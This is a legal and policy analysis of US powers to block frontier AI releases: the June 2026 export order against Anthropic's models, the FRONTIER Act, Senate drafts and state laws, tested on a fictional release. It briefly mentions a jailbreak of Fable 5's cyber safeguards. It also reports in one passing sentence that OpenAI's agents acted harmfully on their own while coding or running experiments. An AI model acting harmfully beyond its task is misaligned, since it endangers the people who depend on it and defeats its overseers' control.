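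Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. According to the Brennan Center (2026), Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Late that night, the company disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

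The Commerce Department didn't publish the order or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the department inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. An order covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig also called the action a first for export controls.

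Export law treats some transfers of technology inside the country as "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, that counts as an export to France. A company can't easily check the citizenship of a chatbot's millions of users, so a ban on foreign users can work as a ban on the whole product.

The order also took effect so quickly because the export act didn't require the department to get a judge's permission or hold a hearing first. The act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies. A company can still appeal within the department or bring a constitutional claim. But a person who willfully violates the act can go to prison for up to 20 years, so few executives would keep a model online during a challenge.

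There are two accounts of the government's reasons. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on Lutnick's letter, which Reuters obtained. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic's public statement concerned a possible "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards against using it to find software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and common to other models, and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

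Both accounts could be true, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak to get help that the model would otherwise refuse. However, Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but could do little about foreign spies wanting a capable model. Without a clearly stated reason, it would have been hard to know what would satisfy the department.

Lutnick ended the restriction after 18 days with another letter, dated 30 June, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Under the letter, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a license was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports. The same day, Anthropic announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would start restoring access on 1 July.

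### From one order to informal approval

OpenAI limited a release without being ordered to. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

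Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, calling the executive order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. In July a White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approved private companies' releases. The same story, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early.

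The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

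This system's legal basis looks weak. A mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June executive order doesn't invoke any. But a developer has little reason to sue, because it could win and still receive an export-control letter about its next model. Waiting 12 days for permission therefore probably seemed a small burden to OpenAI.

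### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) counts three sponsors from each party and describes the bill as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, which had circulated as a draft in June.

Section 8 of the U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or channels of access. By default, it would also apply to modified versions, including fine-tuned models released under a new name, and to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

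The Secretary would start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for notice, the Secretary could skip this step but would have to explain why in writing. The slowest version of the process would go like this:

- **Day 0:** The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately.
- **Day 10:** The developer applies for a hearing, on the last day allowed.
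- **Day 40:** The Secretary decides, having had to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 more days.

A developer that applied on the first day could get a decision by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse a week after that unless a final order replaced it. The developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to rescind an order, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

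Courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. If a provisional order blocked a launch for 45 days and the Secretary then let it lapse without issuing a final one, the developer might never get a court to review the evidence.

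The bill also uses "imminent" more broadly than its ordinary meaning. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in the state laws. The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the harm can be years away. A model could meet this definition today even if the harm was too improbable to satisfy the federal courts' usual test for an injunction.

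The penalties are much larger than those in the state laws. Anyone who violated an emergency order could owe $10 million a day, and a willful violator could face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In the earlier example, where an early release earns an extra $10 million a day in profit, the daily fine alone could cancel the gain.

The US attorney general could also go to court if a developer had violated an order or was "about to violate" one. The judge would have to issue an injunction even without proof of irreparable harm. The bill therefore avoids two problems with the state injunction clauses by covering threatened violations and clearly replacing the strict test that federal judges would otherwise apply.

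### The ordinary duties in the same bill

Below the level of an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would give large developers much the same duties as the Illinois law: a safety framework, transparency reports and a yearly audit. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, which settles a question that the state laws leave open. The federal attorney general, and any state attorney general who had joined the bill's reporting system, could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. (The bill would also preempt most state rules on the same subjects.)

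Large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement, much as in New York and Illinois. The penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day, ten times the state penalty.

The bill counts a company as a large developer if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A new laboratory with rich investors and few customers would therefore usually come under the bill's rules sooner than under the states' $500 million revenue test.

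The largest companies, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend fixes. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

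A bad report wouldn't stop a release by itself. The developer would have to respond and describe what it planned to do, but the bill doesn't list refusing a recommended fix as a violation. The verifier would mainly provide evidence. An official deciding whether to issue an emergency order would have a report from someone who had seen the unredacted records, which no state attorney general is sure to get before a launch.

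### What the bill would have changed in June

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. The bill doesn't mention the Anthropic order, but it came three weeks after Lutnick lifted the order.

The limit depends on the government's stated reason. Lutnick's letter reportedly concerned foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that the clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on such a risk. A judge would then have to decide what the government's real reason was, which courts find difficult in national security cases. A drafter could close this gap by applying the limit to any order that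 takes a frontier model off the US market, whatever the reason.

### Other proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. Under the bill, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

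The senators hadn't published a text, and they were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. If the court could look at the evidence afresh, the developer would have a much better chance of winning than under the FRONTIER Act's deferential test. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed her own framework in October.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill relies on criminal penalties, and the magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalize AI that people already use. Under a ban, an agency would have no individual releases to approve, so most disputes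 would be about whether a system had one of the listed traits.

The next table compares the powers for which there is a text or a reasonably detailed report. It includes the export-control law because the government has already used it.

| Measure | What it forbids | Who decides | Time limit | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Deploying without taking part in testing | No approval decision | None for the tests | At least $1 million a day | None in the bill |
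| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Whatever the order suspends or restricts | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if willful | Hearing within the department, then federal court in Washington, DC |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, as reported | Releasing a model that the government has blocked | Federal government | Not reported | Not reported | Federal court |
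| Export-control order, as in June 2026 | Giving foreign nationals access without a license | Commerce Department | None | Up to 20 years in prison if willful | Within the department, with little judicial review |

The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) expects them to be more willing to pass AI legislation but notes that the White House may be unreceptive.

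### Anthropic's change of position

In 2024 Anthropic objected to letting California penalize a developer over the quality of its safety protocol before any harm had occurred. By June 2026 it wanted the federal government to be able to block a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic two days later.

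The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay would make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, hire outside evaluators and disclose the results. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would tie civil penalties to worldwide annual revenue and increase them for repeated violations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from picking lenient ones.

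The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan with a proposal that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. Anthropic's plan, which the institute likens to aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment.

Anthropic kept this position after it lost access to its own product. In a statement reported in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the procedure, but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in a statute.

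*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace development at the frontier. The government could block risky training under this outline, so it could act months before a release. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

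The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. A fixed wait is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. An inspector could compare the date training finished with the date researchers started using the model. But the wait restricts only internal research, so the company could still sell the model to the public during that time.

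Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver needs to stop. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

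Testing rules that small companies would struggle to afford are easier to criticize as regulatory capture than a blocking power that the government first used on Anthropic itself.

### Speed and certainty against secrecy and misuse

Speed is the best argument for letting a federal agency block a release. Anthropic took down two models within hours of an order, while a state attorney general might need weeks just to get a subpoena answered. Even a few days can be too long if a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

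An agency can also build up knowledge between cases by hiring testers, setting standards and comparing different companies' models. The Commerce Department had apparently done too little of this by June. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work" and no hiring of the necessary experts, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. His criticism is of how the government used its power, and a statute could fix much of the problem with funding and published tests.

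Political misuse is harder to fix. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was fighting the designation in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was part of the same feud. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival he had invested in release its own.

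The evidence that the government's action in June was politically motivated is mixed. The government singled out Anthropic, although the company maintained that other models had the same weakness. But it also restricted OpenAI's next model, and the Center concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Secrecy makes it almost impossible for outsiders to determine the motive, which is a good reason to object to the secrecy either way.

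The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding the details of a jailbreak, but not the existence of the order, its legal basis or what the developer has to do to get it lifted. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly this distinction. The Secretary would publish final orders with redactions and send Congress a copy of every order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. But the bill doesn't require publication of provisional orders, so the public might not learn for the first 45 days why a model had disappeared.

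The bill's protections against misuse also depend heavily on one person. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire, would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and decide the appeal within the department. An under secretary for AI security would advise the Secretary, who could ignore the advice. A state attorney general is also a politician, but must convince a judge before a developer has to stop. The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override an order, which might restrain a president but would probably be slow.

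Agencies also make honest mistakes. If the vulnerability in Fable 5 really was minor and common to other models, the order removed a useful product and left the danger almost unchanged. At the $10 million a day assumed earlier, 18 days offline would cost a developer $180 million, and a full 135 days under the FRONTIER Act would cost $1.35 billion. Users lose too, including companies that rely on a model to find flaws in their own software. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the administration's restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

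Supporters could answer that a mistaken order costs money and can end within weeks, while a mistaken release could kill people. This argument is strong for short emergency orders based on specific evidence, but weaker for requiring approval of every model, since all releases would have to wait and most presumably aren't catastrophic. Officials might also become too cautious, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but would seldom notice the benefits lost by delaying one.

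A blocking power also makes the prior-restraint problem more serious, because an official rather than a judge would stop the release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

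The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor, not the exhibitor, to go to court, and let the censor hold up a film only briefly before a judge promptly ruled. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite, since the developer has to sue and may have to wait 45 days before a judge can look at the evidence. If courts decided that publishing weights is speech and treated an emergency order like film censorship, they would probably strike down that part of the bill. A drafter could reduce the risk by requiring the government to seek a judge's approval within a few days of any order that stops a developer from publishing weights.

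## Testing the laws on one model release

The example in this section is fictional. A large developer finishes training a model on 1 August 2027 and plans to release it 60 days later, on Thursday 30 September. On 10 September a test suggests that the model could give serious help with a biological weapon. The managers decide that the safeguards are good enough and approve the release anyway. On Monday 20 September, ten days before the release, an employee reports this to the attorney general.

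Suppose each of six regimes applies in turn, including the repealed, vetoed and unfinished ones. The company is large enough to be covered by all of them. Its framework requires managers to review test results before a release but doesn't forbid any release, and the managers have followed it. The company has only trained and tested the model so far, and will run it on its own servers.

### How much time the state would have

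Twenty days between a final test and a release is close to the time federal officials have considered for outside testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, that would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before it goes on the market. The June 2026 executive order allows voluntary testing up to 30 days before release. The nonprofit evaluator METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. The enacted state laws don't require transparency reports to include test dates, so a reader may not be able to tell how long managers had to consider a bad result.

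Courts can act within days in an emergency. In 1971 a judge temporarily stopped *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers on the day the government sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case 15 days later. In 2018 several states sued over Defense Distributed's gun files and got a restraining order the next day. Without an emergency order, the wait is much longer. California sued Uber and Lyft on 5 May 2020 and got a preliminary injunction on 10 August, 97 days later.

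In California an ordinary motion needs at least 16 court days' notice, so a judge couldn't hear one filed on 21 September until mid-October. For an emergency order, the attorney general normally must notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. If the state's lawyers wrote the papers by Tuesday night and gave notice on Wednesday morning, a judge could hear the request on Thursday 23 September, a week before the release. Even if the employee waited until Monday 27 September, a hearing on the 29th would be barely possible.

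### The results

| Regime | First day the government could act | What it could ask for | What it would have to prove | Could it stop the release in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | 20 September | Restraining order, injunction or shutdown, and a fine | A probable violation and an imminent risk to public safety | Perhaps |
| SB 1047, as passed | 20 September | Restraining order, then an injunction | A probable violation | Probably |
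| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 20 September if the judge accepts a threatened violation, otherwise 30 September | Restraining order, then an injunction | That the release would probably create an unreasonable risk | Probably |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | 20 September, but only to investigate | Documents and testimony | There is no violation to prove | No |
| California SB 53 | 20 September, but only to investigate | Documents and testimony | There is no violation to prove | No |
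| Senate draft of September 2026, as reported | 20 September, or earlier if the government takes part in testing | An order blocking the release | Not reported, beyond the government judging the model unsafe | Yes, unless a court suspends the order |

The dates are based on the assumption that the government learns of the danger from the employee. In theory, California could have sued under SB 1047 before August if the company's safety protocol was inadequate, but the attorney general would have had no reason to review the protocol.

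The two rows with a "No" don't depend on fine points of interpretation. The company has committed none of the violations in the penalty clause of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If its transparency report on 30 September describes the test honestly, it can release the model and still comply with the act. If the report hides the test, California can seek a fine, but only after the model is released. The rewritten RAISE Act gives the same result.

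If an executive announced on 21 September that the tests had found no sign of biological risk, that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk under both laws, and the attorney general could then sue before the release. But correcting the statement wouldn't stop the launch.

### Why SB 1047 as passed would probably have worked

The state's easiest argument would come from the company's protocol. The California Legislature required the protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would shut a model down. If the test result met one of those conditions and the managers carried on, the company would already have failed to implement its protocol. If the conditions were too loose to cover serious help with a biological weapon, the attorney general could argue that the protocol fell short of reasonable care. Either way, the judge would have a violation to consider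 before 30 September.

The company would have two decent defenses. The first is that its safeguards block the dangerous answers, and the state would need an expert to dispute that within a couple of days. The second is that an ordinary person could find the same information elsewhere, since the bill didn't count harm from such information. The state could largely rebut the second defense if the test report compared people using the model with people using only a search engine, but not if the test only asked the model factual questions about pathogens.

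A restraining order would hold the release for only two or three weeks while the judge prepared to hear the request for a preliminary injunction. That might be long enough to run a second test or repair the safeguards. But if Brookings was right that the attorney general had to wait for actual or imminent harm, the state would also have to convince the judge that the harm was "imminent".

### The word "imminent" in the April draft

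An injunction under the April 2024 draft would depend on whether the risk was imminent. The company would argue that nobody will finish a weapon in October, and that a danger months away isn't imminent. The attorney general would argue that the risk begins when the model goes on sale in ten days, even if an attack would take a year to prepare.

The attorney general's reading seems better, because the other one would make the power almost useless against biological weapons. By the time an attack was days away, the attacker would no longer need the model. But "imminent" normally means soon, and a judge asked to stop a billion-dollar launch might well apply that meaning.

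The rest of the case would be easier than under the passed bill. Under California's April draft, a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The protocol also had to specify which test results would rule out such a capability, with a margin for safety. The company didn't get those results on 10 September. It could still claim that its safeguards were sufficient, but it would have to explain why a test that failed to rule out the danger shouldn't count against it.

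### The timing problem in the first RAISE Act

Under the June 2025 text that AGORA archives, a developer has until deployment to meet almost all its safety duties. On 20 September, the company could therefore say that it still has ten days to comply, even with the duty to let the attorney general see the nearly unredacted protocol.

If a New York judge refused to forbid a threatened violation, the attorney general could not file until the morning of the launch. The model might be on sale for a day or two before a court ordered the company to switch it off. If the model runs on the company's servers, that delay would do fairly little harm, though a determined user could learn a lot in two days.

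The employee's evidence would also help the state show that a terrorist's misuse of the model was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities. The company would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, since its own test had pointed to it. The state would find it harder to prove that the misuse was a probable consequence, because most dangerous models will probably never help anyone carry out a massacre.

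SB 1047's supporters don't seem to have thought much about this timing problem. One of the Future of Life Institute's two examples of a court order assumes the model is already on sale.

### What the Senate draft leaves open

The row for the Senate draft is the least certain in the table because it rests on news reports. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

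How soon the government could act depends on how it would learn about the test. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the secretary could ask at any time, a request in August might have revealed the result soon after 10 September. Stan reports that Senator Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. A federal official might then have been present when the test went wrong. If neither proposal survived, the secretary would depend on the employee as much as a state does, and the state attorney general would have to pass on the employee's warning.

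Once the secretary knew, ten days would be enough time to stop the release, since Anthropic disabled two models within hours of the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. The release would go ahead on schedule if a federal judge suspended the secretary's order within a week, but that seems unlikely because the judge would have to overrule the government's view of a biological weapons test at short notice.

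### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows whether the government could still act in time if one fact were different. In the last column, the company never releases the model but starts using it for its own work on 30 September.

| Regime | No employee speaks up | The framework forbids the release | The company will publish the weights | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, but only before publication | Unclear |
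| SB 1047, as passed | Probably not | Probably | Probably, but only before publication | Possibly |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Probably not | Probably | Probably, but only before publication | Possibly |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Probably, through the Unfair Competition Law | No | No |
| Senate draft, as reported | Only if the government sees the test results | Yes | Yes, but only before publication | Not under the reported terms |

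#### No employee speaks up

Without the employee, the attorney general would probably have heard nothing before 30 September. Under SB 1047 as passed, the officer's signed statement wasn't due until 30 days after the release. The yearly audit could have uncovered the test, but if its report was equally likely to arrive on any day of the year, it had about a 5% chance of arriving in the 20 days before the release.

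SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had one rule that might have required the company to report. Both counted a critical failure of "administrative controls" as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and gave developers 72 hours to report it to the attorney general. If the protocol had required the safety team's approval and the managers had overruled the team on 13 September, the report could have been due on 16 September. The managers in this example followed their own procedure, so there was arguably no reportable failure. The enacted laws have no similar category of incident.

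An employee might also complain inside the company first. SB 1047 required an anonymous internal channel, but the company only had to send monthly updates to the person who complained. Someone who used the channel on 10 September might not have received a reply until 10 October, ten days after the release.

Under the Secure AI Act, the NSA would have had the model by 9 September, a day before the company's own test, and might have found the same danger. But King & Spalding note that the bill wouldn't require government approval before a release or force the developer to fix anything, so on its own it would give the government a warning without stopping the release.

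#### The framework forbids the release

Suppose the company's framework rules out releasing any model that could give serious help with a biological weapon. This would matter most in California, where the release would break SB 53, so the attorney general could seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge could hear the case on 23 September, as under SB 1047, though the company would argue that SB 53 doesn't allow an injunction.

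New York's attorney general could give the required five days' notice on 21 September and still go to court before the launch. However, the attorney general would struggle to show repeated or persistent illegality before a first breach.

In either state, the managers might delete the sentence before the hearing, as Developer A could in the earlier example, but that might not protect the company. The New York State Senate's text and California's both require a framework to cover how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger updates. If the framework says that the company changes its limits only after a review by the safety team, deleting the sentence over the weekend without that review could itself be a failure to comply. A vaguer framework would give the attorney general a much weaker case.

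SB 1047 had a stricter version of this rule. The protocol had to describe in detail the procedure for modifying it, so a company that wanted to be free to change its limits just before a launch had to say so in the protocol.

#### The company publishes the weights

If the company puts the weights on a public website, a court order after 30 September would have almost no effect. The company can take the files down, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and sharing them. The company can't add a missing safeguard to those copies, as it could with a model on its own servers. New York could perhaps tolerate the two-day delay in the original example, but here the same delay would determine whether a court order is effective.

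The difference also appears in the two versions of SB 1047. The April draft defined a full shutdown as covering copies and derivatives on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could be read to include strangers' copies. The passed bill covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This was more realistic, since no developer can switch off a file on someone else's computer, but it meant that an order could work only before the model's release.

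If the attorney general gives notice on Wednesday morning for an emergency hearing on Thursday, the company has a day to upload the model weights. That might break the release ban, but nobody could undo it. Defense Distributed, for example, began posting its gun files early. The state would therefore have good reason to ask the judge for an order without notice, which California allows in some circumstances.

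On the merits, the attorney general would have a stronger case than before. The managers approved the release because they trusted the safeguards, but users can often remove those by fine-tuning a published model. SB 1047's release ban also covered the risk from a model's derivatives, and the protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications. A company that had tested the model only with its safeguards on would have had little evidence to show the judge. But the company's First Amendment argument would also be stronger.

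If the judge wrongly delays publication for three weeks, the company loses some time but can publish the same files in October, whereas publication that is wrongly allowed cannot be undone. This difference is probably the best argument for a short restraining order even when the evidence is thin, but it is a weaker argument for an order that lasts until trial.

#### The model stays inside the company

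If the company instead cancels the public release and gives the model to its own engineers on 30 September, the danger found in the biological weapons test mostly disappears, unless an employee misuses the model or someone steals it. The main remaining risk is that the model does something harmful by itself while writing code or running experiments, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The attorney general would need evidence other than the test report to show that risk, so the table has "possibly" rather than "probably" for SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act.

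Those two measures did at least cover internal use. In July 2024 Foley & Lardner found it unclear how SB 1047's release ban would affect companies using models in-house, because the text then mentioned only commercial and public use. The bill as passed covered most internal uses. For example, a company couldn't count its engineers' use of the model to write products as evaluation.

RAISE had a wider exception, which included evaluating "other frontier models". The company could therefore have used the dangerous model to test its successor without that counting as deployment under the bill. Using it to build the successor would probably have counted, but a developer would have argued that testing and building are hard to separate.

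Under SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act, the model does not count as deployed, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report. It must still send summaries of its assessments of internal risks to the state, by default every three months. If the last summary went out on 29 September, the next might arrive just before the new year, when the engineers would already have used the model for three months. New York's AI office would then only have to consider passing the summary to the attorney general.

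The reported Senate draft refers to blocking a model's release, but this case involves no release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the House draft known as the Great American AI Act would require frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, much as the state laws do. The FRONTIER Act goes further because its emergency orders could suspend internal use.

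Pressure to close the gap grew after the summer's incidents. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", and for mandatory independent audits. An examination before internal use would have to happen much earlier than the tests in this example, because the company could have given the model to its engineers on 2 August, the day after training ended and 39 days before anyone ran the test.
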